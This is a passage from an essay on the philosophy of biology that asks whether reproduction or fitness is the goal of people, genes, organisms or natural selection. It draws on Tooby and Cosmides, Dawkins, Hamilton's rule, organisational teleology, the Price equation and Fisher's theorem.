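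The taste for sugar is still "for" getting calories in the sense that this is its selected function. Yudkowsky uses the example of a screwdriver to show that such a purpose need not be a goal of the thing that has it. Someone designed a Phillips screwdriver to turn screws, but it will not change shape to fit a flat-head screw. A murderer may use it as a weapon, and a child may later use it as a chisel. The designer's intention explains why the screwdriver exists, but the tool itself contains only the shape, not the intention. Similarly, the history of a taste receptor explains why a person has it, but does not settle what that person wants.

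Unlike screwdrivers, people have goals, and some makers do build the result they want into the thing they make, as Deep Blue's designers did. The screwdriver example therefore shows only that a maker's purpose need not end up inside the product. Whether a person has fitness as a goal depends on what is in that person's head, which we can investigate only by studying brains and behaviour.

### Whether anything could aim at fitness

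Tooby and Cosmides (1989) also make the stronger claim, in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Generation of Culture, Part I*, that a mind that works as a general maximiser of inclusive fitness is "impossible even in principle". Three years later they wrote that goals such as "maximize your fitness" are "probably impossible to instantiate in any computational system". If they are right, the popular description of a human being includes a goal that no program could have.

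In their 1990 paper, Tooby and Cosmides summarise their argument that an all-purpose maximiser could only choose at random. To choose well, an animal needs a rule that connects a cue with an outcome, and any such connection holds in some environments and fails in others. For example, having grown up with someone was a sign of kinship among foragers but not in a kibbutz. An all-purpose maximiser would have to succeed in every possible environment. Across all of these, any cue would go with any outcome equally often, so no cue would carry information.

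This shows that nothing can maximise fitness in every possible environment, but a thing can have a goal it cannot always reach. No rule would keep an animal warm in all of them either, yet Tooby and Cosmides give "stay warm" as an example of a goal that evolved mechanisms probably contain.

An important difference between warmth and fitness is that an animal soon feels whether it is getting warmer. The anthropologist Edward Hagen stresses this difference in *Response to Buller* (1998), arguing that nobody can maximise fitness without time travel, because a person's fitness can be known only in the future. But people often act for results they will never see. A forester who plants oaks has to estimate what the wood will be like in a century and may be wrong, but good timber is still the goal.

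Symons compares a mind whose basic rule was to rear as many offspring as possible to a chess program consisting only of the rule "win". Such a program could not play, because it could not work out which moves lead to a win. But with the rules of chess and enough computing power, it would become the exhaustive searcher that Hsu described and would play perfectly. The comparison therefore supports a weaker claim, that a goal is useless without knowledge and a way to work out what to do. Working out what to do is much harder in life than in chess, because nobody has a complete list of life's rules.

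Yudkowsky accepts something like the weaker claim. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) he describes a being that values only its reproductive success. It would eat because it knew that starving creatures do not reproduce, so it would not need a separate feeling of hunger. It would stop eating fatty food as soon as it learned that such food was no longer useful. It would investigate its surroundings, provided it knew that ancestors who did so had left more descendants. Yudkowsky concludes that such a being is possible in principle, but that selection had no practical way to produce one.

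An early human who set out to maximise inclusive fitness would have done badly, partly for lack of knowledge. Biologists arrived at the concept only in the twentieth century, and they took longer still to understand how behaviour such as returning favours contributes to it.

The order in which abilities evolved also mattered. Animals were learning from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. A child who liked the taste of fatty food would eat it in autumn without having to foresee the winter. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. This was a much smaller change than replacing every reward with a single abstract goal and a large stock of inborn knowledge about how to achieve it. People therefore have what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire". They love their children,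 seek status, enjoy sex and listen to Bach, whether or not any of it leads to descendants.

Nobody has tested this account by experiment, and doing so would be hard. But it has an advantage over the claim of impossibility, because it is consistent with a person deciding to have as many descendants as possible. Yudkowsky allows that a billion more years of selection might turn an intelligent species into true fitness-maximisers.

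### Symons and Turke on counting children

Around 1990, anthropologists disagreed about whether the number of children people have is good evidence about human adaptations. Many had been measuring whether particular customs increased reproduction. Paul Turke defended this work as a way to discover how the human mind evolved, but Symons argued that it could hardly ever show this.

One case they disagreed about came from Napoleon Chagnon's research among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. Chagnon had found that men who had killed had more children, on average, than other men of about the same age. Turke, as Symons quotes him, took a correlation between fierceness and reproductive success as evidence that striving for a fierce reputation is a "facultative" adaptation, one that appears only under certain conditions. Symons pointed out that Chagnon had measured killing, not reputation. More importantly,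 one cannot tell from the correlation what motivated the men. They might have wanted revenge, or whatever their neighbours admired, and killers could have had more children in either case.

Symons also described cases in which counting offspring would mislead. If fever helps mammals fight infection, it is an adaptation, but the animals with the highest fevers might still leave the fewest young because they are the most severely infected. In other cases the count is useless. People who get out of the way of oncoming trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but explaining how they do it requires studying perception and movement.

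Turke objected that nobody can observe the ancestral past, and asked why the last 500 human generations should matter less than the 500 before them. Tooby and Cosmides replied that the last 500 don't matter less, but that they should be compared with the last 50,000, because complex adaptations take a long time to form. They likened studying present-day reproduction to studying today's wind at the Grand Canyon, which might explain the top 0.02 millimetres of sediment but not the 3,000 metres beneath.

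Tooby and Cosmides did not deny that people had been reproducing successfully. The human population had grown from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years. But they attributed most or all of this growth to better food production and public health, which could have hidden the effects of many other mechanisms that no longer helped people reproduce.

Symons is right that a count of children cannot by itself identify an adaptation. He accepts that such counts can help when they reveal something about how an organism is designed, as in the great tit experiments, where researchers moved chicks between nests to test a specific hypothesis. Nobody can assign children to human families in this way, but fertility figures may still suggest ideas worth testing. Tooby and Cosmides thought one of Turke's ideas was promising. Turke suggested that prosperous women who live far from their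 relatives may feel poor, and so have fewer children, because they judge their resources by how much family help is available.

### Motives that people might not know about

In 1988, Daly and Wilson rejected the idea that people who say they don't care about fitness might still be pursuing it unconsciously. They wrote that no one imagines fitness to be a "superordinate" goal, meaning one that all of a person's other goals serve. The philosopher David Buller agreed, but in *DeFreuding Evolutionary Psychology* (1999) he accused evolutionary psychologists of denying that people have one hidden desire for fitness, then reintroducing the idea by crediting them with several hidden desires for the components of fitness.

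One of Buller's examples comes from the researchers Robin Baker and Mark Bellis, who found that women were more likely to have sex outside their relationship when they were ovulating. They attributed this to an unconscious motive to obtain better genes than the regular partner's. They also suggested that a man who "accidentally" leaves a condom inside a woman may be following unconscious programming to reproduce. Buller asks why, in that case, such accidents are not more common and women don't forget their pills more often, since people are clever enough to achieve their aims more consistently. He thinks the simpler explanation is that they have no such motives, and that a woman sleeps with her lover because she desires him.

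He traces the mistake to two meanings of the phrase "in order to". If I go to the freezer in order to get ice cream, a representation of getting ice cream is one of the causes of my going. If a male lion kills cubs in order to make their mother fertile again, the phrase means that killing cubs had this effect among ancestral lions and helped them reproduce. A careless writer can combine the two meanings, say that a person wants sex in order to reproduce, and then suppose that reproduction must be an unconscious motive. This is a version of the confusion between proximate and ultimate causes that Mayr warned about.

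In his posted reply, Hagen conceded that inferences of this kind are wrong and that some prominent evolutionists had made them, but he denied that they were typical. A woman may prefer men with symmetrical bodies because symmetry was once associated with good genes, but what she wants is an attractive partner. She does not know that her brain is assessing symmetry, just as she does not know how it judges distance, and neither process is an unconscious desire.

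Hagen also thought Buller had made ordinary motives seem more transparent than they are. A man may say he is angry because his partner promised to cook dinner and didn't, when he is obviously jealous. It makes sense to say he is unaware of his jealousy. But jealousy is a feeling about his partner and a rival, and Hagen agreed that it would be nonsense to credit him with an unconscious desire to increase his fitness. He and Buller largely agreed about what people want, but disagreed about how often psychologists had mistakenly attributed such a desire to them.

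### Reproduction as a deliberate aim

Intelligence might seem to change this, because a person who can reason about distant consequences can choose reproduction as an aim. Turke, following the biologist Richard Alexander, proposed that consciousness evolved to help people imagine and compare possible actions in new social conditions. He thought this made human behaviour adaptive even in environments our ancestors never encountered.

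Tooby and Cosmides agree that planning is an adaptation that has allowed people to live in many new habitats. But a planner needs a goal and some way of recognising progress towards it, and they argue that both must ultimately come from cues that mattered in the past. Planning therefore makes people better at getting food, sex or status without making fitness their goal. Symons adds that most people in industrial societies consciously choose to have far fewer children than they know they could. Buller quotes the psychologist David Buss, who asks why men are not all lined up at sperm banks if their goal is to maximise fitness.

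These observations show that few people have adopted the aim, but they don't show that adopting it is impossible. A woman at a fertility clinic treats a blood test result as a sign of progress, though her ancestors had no blood tests and she had to learn what the result means. Someone who has read enough biology could go further and organise their life around inclusive fitness, donating sperm or eggs and dividing money among relatives according to how closely they are related. That person would meet the definition of having a represented goal and would be a counterexample to the claim that no computational system can have inclusive fitness as its goal.

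It may then seem odd that selection did not make such people common, since they should have had more descendants than everyone else. Buller raises a similar difficulty for the view that people have unconscious reproductive goals. He argues that selection should have favoured minds that turned to general reasoning whenever a specialised mechanism kept failing to reach its goal, and he thinks it would be ad hoc to reply that the necessary mutations never arose. Yudkowsky's account suggests a less arbitrary answer. For most of human history, people who wanted sex and loved their children usually had descendants without aiming to, so wanting descendants as well would have made little difference until people could easily have sex without conceiving.

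A person who adopts reproduction as a goal today has acquired it within their own lifetime, perhaps from a religion or a book about evolution, and may give it up again. The goal would be real, but the desires that made it attractive, such as love of children or a wish to be remembered, are much older, and they lead most people to pursue other ends.

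## The views that the goal belongs to the genes, or is to stay alive

If selection gave people desires for food, love and status but not for descendants, the goal of reproducing may belong to something other than the person. In the 1970s the zoologist Richard Dawkins argued that adaptations benefit genes, and many readers took this to mean that genes have the goal and people are their instruments. Some philosophers of biology think instead that an organism's own goal is to stay alive. If either view is right, the popular description of reproduction as a person's goal is wrong.

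### Replicators and vehicles

In Dawkins's terms, a wolf's gene for long legs is a replicator and the wolf is a *vehicle*, a body that carries replicators and affects how many copies of them reach the next generation. Dawkins explains in *This Is My Vision Of "Life"* that both are units of selection, but in different senses. The replicator is copied, while the vehicle does the work that leads to the copying but is not copied.

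A person is a vehicle because sexual reproduction never copies people. A child gets half of each parent's genome, a grandchild has a quarter of it on average, and a great-grandchild an eighth. The later figures are averages because a woman's ovaries shuffle the chromosomes she got from her mother and father, and a particular egg may contain more from one than from the other. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich repeats Dawkins's example that Elizabeth II was a direct descendant of William the Conqueror but quite probably carried none of his genes. Through a single line of thirty generations, the expected share is about one part in a billion. A gene is a stretch of DNA short enough to survive most of this shuffling intact.

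Sex is only part of the reason Dawkins does not count organisms as replicators. A female stick insect can reproduce without mating, and her daughters have nearly the same genome as she has. Dawkins was willing to treat that whole genome as one replicator, but not the insect. In a passage that Quotables (2018) reprints, he points out that if she loses a leg, her daughters do not inherit the loss. Changes in a gene appear in its copies, but offspring generally do not inherit changes to a parent's body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), there are some exceptions, in which organisms pass on changes that do not alter the DNA sequence.

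In *Replicators and Vehicles* (1982), Dawkins argued that adaptations are for the preservation of DNA, but he did not conclude that genes have the goal of copying themselves. He wrote that wings are obviously for flying, but that DNA "is not 'for' anything" and "just is". His claim is about what benefits from adaptations, and a thing can benefit without having a goal, as a lawn benefits from rain. Dawkins may have gone too far in denying DNA any function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that DNA has adaptations of its own, since its structure suits it to replication.

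### Hamilton's rule

The difference between an organism's reproduction and the spread of its genes matters most when an animal gives up offspring of its own to help a relative. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for such help would spread. In its simplest form, the condition is:

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and r is the relatedness between them. For full siblings r is 1/2, for half-siblings 1/4 and for first cousins 1/8. These values measure how much more likely a relative is than a random member of the population to carry a given gene of the helper's. They don't measure overall genetic similarity, since all human beings share most of their DNA.

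Suppose a woman can either have one child or spend the same years helping her sister, who would then raise three extra children. With r = 1/2, b = 3 and c = 1, rb is 1.5, which is greater than c, so a gene that inclined women to help in such circumstances would spread. Counting copies of a rare gene gives the same answer. The woman's own child would have a one in two chance of inheriting it from her, and each of her sister's children would have a one in four chance of carrying it. Her one child would add 0.5 copies on average, and the three extra nieces and nephews would add 0.75. If the women were half-sisters, the three children would add only 0.375 copies, so having her own child would add more.

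The woman who helps has not reproduced, but she has raised her inclusive fitness. In a review of Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith explains that each child her sister has because of her help adds one half to it. Dawkins thought Hamilton should have given up on the individual's fitness and counted genes instead. In straightforward cases the two methods predict the same behaviour, so we cannot use the fact that an animal obeys Hamilton's rule to decide whether the as-if goal is better ascribed to the animal or to its genes.

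### Reproducing without copying

Replicating and reproducing are different, though popular writers often use the words interchangeably. A woman who never has children still copies her genome whenever one of her cells divides, which happens billions of times a day, but all those copies die with her. A woman who has a child has reproduced, but the child is not a copy of her.

Some philosophers therefore define reproduction without mentioning copies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Griesemer requires two things of a "reproducer". Parts of the parent must become parts of the offspring, as an egg cell does, and the offspring must be able to develop until it can reproduce in turn. A photocopied page meets neither requirement, because it contains no part of the original page and cannot make further pages.

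Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks the first requirement is too strict, because some viruses seem to reproduce without passing on any material. He distinguishes reproducers by how much of the work of reproduction they do themselves. A bacterium reproduces with its own machinery. He calls chromosomes and viruses "scaffolded" reproducers because they depend on something else to reproduce them. Other reproducers have parts that can also reproduce, as a human being has cells that divide. A gene on a chromosome needs a cell's machinery to copy it, so if having a reproductive goal depended on reproducing independently, a bacterium would be a better candidate than any gene.

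Selection can also work without exact copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two asexual parents, one of size 0.75 and the other of size 1. The smaller has three offspring, of sizes 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The larger has four, two of size 0.75 and two of size 1.25. None of these four is the same size as its parent, but their average size is 1. Because the larger parent has more offspring, the average size in the population rises from 0.875 to about 0.893. Organisms like these would evolve by natural selection even if nothing in them passed on its structure intact. In existing organisms genes do pass on their structure, so counting them is a convenient way to track evolution, but this doesn't mean that genes have a goal.

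### Stanovich and the interests of genes

Stanovich makes a stronger claim than Dawkins's remark that DNA "just is". He writes that we exist because creating us once served our genes' ends, but he thinks people can now act against those ends, because what is good for a person's genes may be bad for the person. Prospect's review of his book gives the example of contraception, which lets a couple pursue their own pleasure while frustrating the goal that the genes "meant" sex to serve. Stanovich thinks people can use analytic reasoning to override older, automatic impulses when those impulses do not serve them. He calls this the "robot's rebellion", after Dawkins's description of organisms as robots that genes built.

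The psychologist Susan Blackmore, discussing the book, compares a human being to a vehicle exploring Mars. Engineers cannot steer the vehicle moment by moment, because their signals take minutes to reach it, so they must give it general aims and leave the details to its computer. Similarly, genes affect behaviour mainly by helping to build a brain, long before the person uses it in a particular situation. Much of what the person then does may serve their own interests rather than those of the genes.

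The comparison fails in one respect. The engineers want something from their vehicle, but a gene is a stretch of DNA, and nothing can go well or badly for it as it can for a person. Midgley (1979) accused Dawkins of a conceptual blunder here. She wrote that when critics told him that genes, as scientists normally understand them, could not play the part he gave them, he retreated to a more general position about "replicators". The genes in one body also do not always spread by the same means, as the sperm-killing genes of some fruit flies show, so there may be no single outcome that counts as good for "the genes".

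Most of Stanovich's argument does not depend on the word "interests". A trait can spread because it leads to more copies of a gene, even though it makes the people who have it ill or unhappy. Someone who overrides an inherited craving for sugar does so because of what sugar does to her, and she would have the same reason if the craving had spread by chance. But "rebellion" is then misleading, because it implies that there was somebody to obey. A woman who takes the pill may prevent the effects for which selection favoured her desires without disobeying anyone.

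### Staying alive as the organism's own end

A candle flame keeps itself going. Its heat vaporises the wax, keeps the temperature high enough for burning and creates an air current that brings oxygen and removes waste. *Biological organization and cross-generation functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) uses the flame as a simple example of self-maintenance. A living cell also maintains itself, but through many parts that depend on one another. Its membrane keeps chemicals at the concentrations that its reactions need, and those reactions produce the membrane. Its DNA serves as a template for proteins, which decay quickly and need constant replacement.

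Saborido and colleagues call this mutual dependence "closure". Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, had already used it to define what a part is for. On this organisational account, pumping blood is a function of the heart because it helps maintain the body, and the body builds and maintains the heart. A biologist can establish this by examining a living animal, without knowing anything about its ancestors.

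Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, extend the account from the functions of parts to the goal of the whole organism. An organism's activity helps produce the conditions the organism needs to exist, and Mossio and Bich identify its goal with those conditions. A knife's purpose, by contrast, is to cut, not to continue existing, and it has that purpose only because people make and use knives. They think the organism's goal is more basic than anything natural selection can explain, because selection acts on organisms that can already keep themselves alive and breed.

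Yeast has a goal in this sense, so a system need not represent its goal. Such a goal is closer to a behavioural goal, except that the system ceases to exist if it fails. This condition excludes the marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, since a marble that gets stuck halfway still exists. It is less clear that the account excludes whirlpools and ecosystems, which also help to maintain the conditions they depend on. Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, admits that the earlier version left such cases open, and now adds that the system must regulate itself. A cell has components that switch other components on or off in response to its internal state and surroundings, so it does not make all of its proteins all of the time. A whirlpool has no such components. Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, had already questioned whether organisational accounts can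 make goals independent of an observer. An organism will die if its heart stops, but it takes a further argument to show that living is its goal.

The account has more trouble explaining reproduction. A man's sperm do nothing to keep him alive, so by the 2009 definition they seem to have no function. Saborido and colleagues reply that a parent and its offspring together form a self-maintaining organisation that lasts longer than either of them. A body remains the same organism while it replaces its materials, and they think reproduction continues this process on a longer timescale, since part of the parent becomes part of the child. On their view, sperm help to maintain the organisation that produced them.

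Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, object that this gives up what was new about the account. If the organisation includes earlier generations, a trait has its function because of what it did for ancestors, which is how older, historical accounts already defined functions. They add that greylag geese pose a difficulty too, as sperm do, because the geese make calls that stop their young from trying to fly too early, and these calls do nothing to keep the parents alive.

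The reply also weakens the account as a rival to the popular description, because if having a child is one way an organisation stays in existence, "the goal is to stay alive" no longer excludes "the goal is to reproduce". To remain an alternative, the account must be about the individual organism and treat reproduction as something other than a means to survival. Woodford (2016), in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, suggests doing this by giving up the search for one ultimate goal. Warblers fly south to find insects, and he sees no need to add that they find insects in order to breed. Reproduction is then one of several activities that make up a life, and an animal can do the others well without it. Bich similarly lists reproduction with feeding, rest and growth as activities that an organism's regulation can prioritise at different times.

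### What self-preservation predicts

In the online discussion with Tim Tyler, one participant said that self-preservation would predict his own conduct better than reproduction does. He was talking about motives, not closure, and he is probably right about most people on most days. They eat, sleep, look before crossing the road and see a doctor when ill, whether or not they want children. But staying alive helps with almost any aim. A woman who cares only about finishing her novel also has to eat, so we can't tell from her meals whether she values survival for itself.

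Cases in which survival conflicts with something else are more informative. Others in the discussion pointed out that parents will put themselves between an attacker and their children, and that airlines have to remind passengers to put on their own oxygen masks before helping anyone else. One participant thought self-preservation was mostly a means to reproduction, and expected people to value their own survival less as they grew older and had more children. Another replied that natural selection may have made this trade-off between survival and reproduction without people inheriting the reason for it. A person might value staying alive and not value reproduction at all, and so have no trade-off to make.

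### Salmon, sterile workers and grandmothers

A sockeye salmon stops feeding as it returns from the sea, swims up its native river on stored energy, spawns, and dies within weeks. Kokanee, a form of sockeye that lives in lakes, usually spawn and die at about four years old. In 1961 the physiologist O. H. Robertson reported in *Prolongation of the Life Span of Kokanee Salmon by Castration Before Beginning of Gonad Development* that some kokanee lived to about eight after he removed their sex organs when they were young. Becoming ready to breed therefore sets off the changes that kill the fish, and exhaustion is not the whole explanation.

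A biologist who assumed that a salmon's goal was to stay alive would not expect it to use up its reserves on one spawning journey and then die. One who assumed that its goal was to leave descendants could make sense of this, since few fish would survive a second journey and reserves saved for one would mostly be wasted. Saborido and colleagues could say that the fish and its young form one organisation, which survives, but this explains the death only by counting reproduction as survival. However, the salmon does not help us decide whether the goal belongs to the organism or its genes, because spawning both reproduces the organism and copies its genes.

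Sterile worker insects show that genes can spread without their carrier reproducing or staying alive. In some ant species the workers have no ovaries. A honeybee worker has ovaries but rarely lays eggs, and if she stings a mammal, her barbed sting usually tears out of her body and she dies. Neither "reproduce" nor "stay alive" describes what she does. The genes that make her a worker spread because the queen, and the young queens and males that the workers raise, carry copies of them.

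Biologists have often explained the bees' behaviour by how they inherit chromosomes. A male develops from an unfertilised egg and has only one set of chromosomes, so all his sperm are alike and his daughters by one queen have a relatedness of 3/4 instead of 1/2. But a honeybee queen mates with a dozen or so males, which lowers the average relatedness between workers to about 0.3. A worker's relatedness to her own son is 1/2, so relatedness alone gives her no reason to prefer sisters. Hamilton's rule can still favour helping because c is small, since other workers eat most of the eggs that a worker lays. Woodford prefers to say that workers serve the reproduction of the colony, which he treats as a larger organism. On both accounts, a worker's behaviour serves something other than her own reproduction.

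Human beings are a milder case of the same problem. Most women can no longer conceive by about the age of fifty, but many live for decades afterwards, including in societies without modern medicine. Few other mammals live long after they stop being fertile, though killer whales and a few other toothed whales do. If a woman's body were organised only for having children of her own, it would be hard to see why it lasts so long. The view that an organism's goal is to maintain itself fits her continued life better, but doesn't explain why her ovaries stop working so much earlier than her heart.

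Many biologists think the answer is grandchildren. In *Fitness benefits of prolonged post-reproductive lifespan in women*, Lahdenperä and colleagues (2004) used records of Finnish and Canadian families from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and found that women had about two extra grandchildren for every ten years they lived beyond fifty. A woman's relatedness is 1/4 to a grandchild and 1/2 to a child, so by Hamilton's reckoning two extra grandchildren count as much as one extra child. Some of this effect may arise because people in healthier or richer families both lived longer and had more children, just as well-fed birds lay larger clutches.

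Extra grandchildren may explain why women live past fifty, but they don't explain why women stop having children. Natural selection would favor stopping only if a woman passed on more of her genes by helping to raise grandchildren than by having more children herself. *The evolution of premature reproductive senescence and menopause in human females* (Hill and Hurtado, 1991) compared the two for the Ache, who were hunter-gatherers in Paraguay, and found that grandmothers' help was too small. Another possibility is that women's fertility never came to end earlier. Chimpanzees also lose their fertility at around fifty, if they live that long, so humans may have evolved longer lives while the age at which fertility ends stayed the same.

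Whatever the reason women live so long, a grandmother who cooks for her daughter's children usually just wants them to be fed and happy, and she may want the same for a child her daughter has adopted.

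## The view that selection has no goal to hand down

Many philosophers of biology deny that natural selection has the goal of reproduction, because a process that sorts variants does not want anything. They reject the common view that evolution wanted human beings to have children, gave them desires as a means to that end, and has since lost out to contraception. Okasha defends some talk of organisms as agents, but he would stop describing selection as one. Veit (2021) reports in *Agential thinking* that Okasha objects because describing selection this way encourages people to think that it steers populations toward ever higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms.

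People can still have goals if this view is right. They just can't have inherited one from the process that produced them.

### Deliberation and selection

A person choosing between two jobs imagines how each would turn out and compares the results with what they want. They may turn down both for a plan that will take ten years to succeed. Selection involves no imagined outcomes or wants, so a variant that no organism carries has no effect, however useful it would be. A variant that reduces its bearers' offspring now will tend to become rarer, even if it would be invaluable in a thousand generations.

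Treating organisms as if they made choices, as biologists do with clutch size, can therefore mislead. In a 1998 essay, the philosopher Elliott Sober called this approach the "heuristic of personification" and described cases where it gives the wrong answer.

One of them involves the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each either cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who cares only about their own score and cannot influence the other player has a reason to defect, because defecting scores more whatever the other player does.

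Now suppose that the players are organisms that inherit one of the two behaviours, and that points are offspring. The organisms don't need minds. Sober says the same of the related term "altruist", which in everyday use applies only to creatures with minds but in biology has no such requirement. Suppose also that half the population cooperates, and that relatives live near one another, so individuals meet their own type six times out of ten and someone at random the other four times. Cooperators then average 2.4 offspring and defectors 1.8, so cooperation spreads. The argument for defecting compares two choices for one individual with the same partner, whereas selection depends on how each type does with the partners it actually meets.

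Sober also discussed a prisoner's dilemma that the same players repeat a known number of times, say ten. Two careful reasoners can work backwards. No round follows the tenth, so neither player can reward the other for cooperating in it, and both will defect. That leaves no reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

A population cannot reason backwards like this. Some of its members might always defect while the rest play "tit for tat", which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. If they meet at random, tit for tat spreads as long as more than one individual in 17 plays it. A mutant that played tit for tat for nine rounds and then defected would do better still, and might begin the collapse that the two reasoners foresaw. But the collapse cannot begin without such a mutant, and one may never arise.

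### The Price equation

The mathematics of selection does not contain a target either. Grafen's project of linking selection to optimisation starts from a short form of the Price equation that covers selection alone. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, derives the full version:

change in average z = cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z can be any characteristic, such as leg length, and w is now relative fitness, an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. The covariance again gives the change due to selection. The last term, which is new, gives the change that happens in transmission, for example through mutation. Δz is the difference between a parent's value and the average value of its offspring, and E means the average over all parents.

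The Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it is true of any population, whether z is rising or falling and whether it is leg length or the number of spots on a wing. Nothing in the equation stands for a value that z is supposed to reach. An equation describing a room with a thermostat, by contrast, would include the thermostat's setting, and changing that setting would change the temperature the room reached. The Price equation also covers only one generation at a time. A biologist has to measure w again for the next, because longer legs may no longer help.

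### How selection can lower fitness

Selection can make a population less fit, which counts against the idea that its target is fitness itself. This happens in a prisoner's dilemma where individuals meet at random. In a population of only cooperators, each individual has 3 offspring on average. A mutant defector in that population has 5, and its offspring inherit its behaviour. If p is the proportion of cooperators, a cooperator can expect 3p offspring and a defector 1 + 4p, which is always more. Defectors therefore keep spreading until almost no cooperators are left, and the average number of offspring falls towards 1.

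When half the population cooperates, cooperators average 1.5 offspring and defectors 3, so the overall average is 2.25. In the Price equation, let z be 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. The relative fitnesses are 2/3 and 4/3, and their covariance with z is −1/6. The equation's last term is zero because offspring behave as their parents did. The proportion of cooperators therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3. In the new generation both types meet fewer cooperators, so cooperators average 1 offspring and defectors about 2.33. Average fitness falls from 2.25 to about 1.89, then to about 1.50 one generation later.

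Something similar happens in phage φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. *The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness* describes competition between two types of this virus inside the same host cells. One type did better than the other when rare, but average fitness was lower once it had taken over. *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models* applies the same reasoning to cancer, with each type of cell becoming more common in proportion to its advantage over the average cell. The cells that win may kill the patient and die as a result.

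### Fisher's theorem

Selection often raises average fitness. The geneticist Ronald Fisher proved that the increase in average fitness due to selection equals the genetic variance in fitness, a result he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. This variance measures how much individuals differ in fitness because of what they have inherited. It can't be negative, so selection's direct contribution to average fitness can't be negative either.

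Many biologists took Fisher's theorem to mean that average fitness always rises, and decided he was wrong when simple models showed it falling. Gardner credits George Price with showing that the theorem is correct but covers only part of the change in average fitness.

The game shows both parts. If half the population again cooperated, and each type kept its present fitness in the next generation, the cooperators would then be one third of the population and average 1.5 offspring, while the other two thirds would average 3. The overall average would rise from 2.25 to 2.5. This increase of 0.25 is selection's direct contribution. It equals the genetic variance (0.5625) divided by average fitness (2.25), a division that Fisher's theorem leaves out when fitness is relative, because average relative fitness is 1. But both types do worse than before because there are fewer cooperators to benefit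 from, which lowers the average by 0.61, to 1.89. Fisher called this kind of loss "deterioration of the environment", which in this game means the other players.

Average fitness rises when no such loss occurs, or when the loss is smaller than the gain. Suppose some bacteria survive a drug better than others, all of them reproduce by simple division, and their survival does not depend on which types surround them. As long as conditions stay the same, average fitness will rise as the hardier bacteria take over. Sexual reproduction can interfere with this by breaking up successful combinations of genes. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* credits the geneticist Sewall Wright with recognising that selection can lower average fitness when a type's success depends on how common it is.

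Gardner still thinks that Fisher's theorem shows what adaptations are for. Selection's direct contribution always favours fitter individuals, so organisms come to look designed to maximise their own fitness, or their inclusive fitness if they interact with relatives. In his example, selfish individuals do better than selfless ones, so selfishness spreads and everyone ends up worse off. The assumption that individuals are trying to maximise their own fitness correctly predicts this outcome. In his view, the models that showed average fitness falling refuted only the idea that adaptations exist for the good of the species.

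He is right about the prediction, but the as-if goal in it belongs to the individual organism. Each defector acts as if it were trying to have more offspring, but as defectors spread, every organism has fewer. If selection were trying to raise fitness, it would be failing in this population. We could instead say it was trying to spread defection, but then it would need a different goal in a population where cooperation spreads.

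### One history, many possible goals

Anyone who thinks evolution has a goal has to say what it is. It might be to make as many DNA molecules as possible, to give organisms as many descendants as possible, to copy genetic information in any material, or to make some pattern persist. In the past, what served one of these goals usually served the others. For example, a rabbit that raises twelve healthy young advances all four.

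Some possible futures would meet one proposed goal but not another. Chemists have made synthetic molecules that can store genetic information as DNA does. Suppose people someday replaced all the DNA in their bodies with such a molecule, kept the information the same, and went on having children. This would be a disaster if the goal were to make DNA, but it would not affect a goal of having descendants. Suppose instead that parents replaced most of their children's genes with ones that engineers had designed. The parents would still have children to raise, and perhaps many grandchildren, but little of their own genetic information would survive. If humans died out and left machines that carried on their culture, we could say that a pattern had persisted, but not a genetic one.

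The history of life fits all of these supposed goals reasonably well, so we can't use it to single out one as evolution's goal. This makes it hard to say whether humans have succeeded or failed by evolution's standard, a question that often comes up when people compare evolution with training AI systems.

If long-legged wolves also tend to have grey coats, a biologist can sometimes use experiments to find out whether the legs or the coats helped them catch prey. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini doubted that the theory of natural selection could support this distinction, since selection has no mind with which to prefer one trait to the other. In his 2010 reply, Sober defended the distinction between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it. He had earlier illustrated it with a child's toy in which balls fall through levels of progressively smaller holes. Only the smallest balls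 reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small ones, because their size let them through, and this is true even though the toy has no mind.

Sober's distinction lets us ask which property made a difference, but the answer doesn't give us a goal. If someone drops a small bead into the toy, its size explains why it falls through. We don't have to decide whether the holes were "aiming" at small balls or at small objects in general. Similarly, organisms with synthetic genes would evolve by natural selection if they varied and their offspring inherited the differences, but that would not show that evolution had achieved its goal by other means. Nothing that happens to a lineage counts as a failure of selection, as it could if selection had a goal. When one variety of rabbit dies out because another leaves more young, selection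 has worked as usual.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, point out that we can say a cheetah's goal is to catch prey or to produce offspring, depending on the timescale we choose. We can at least study a cheetah's brain and see what it does when the two goals conflict. We can't do the same for selection, because it has no brain and no behaviour apart from the changes it is supposed to explain.

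### Darwinian paranoia

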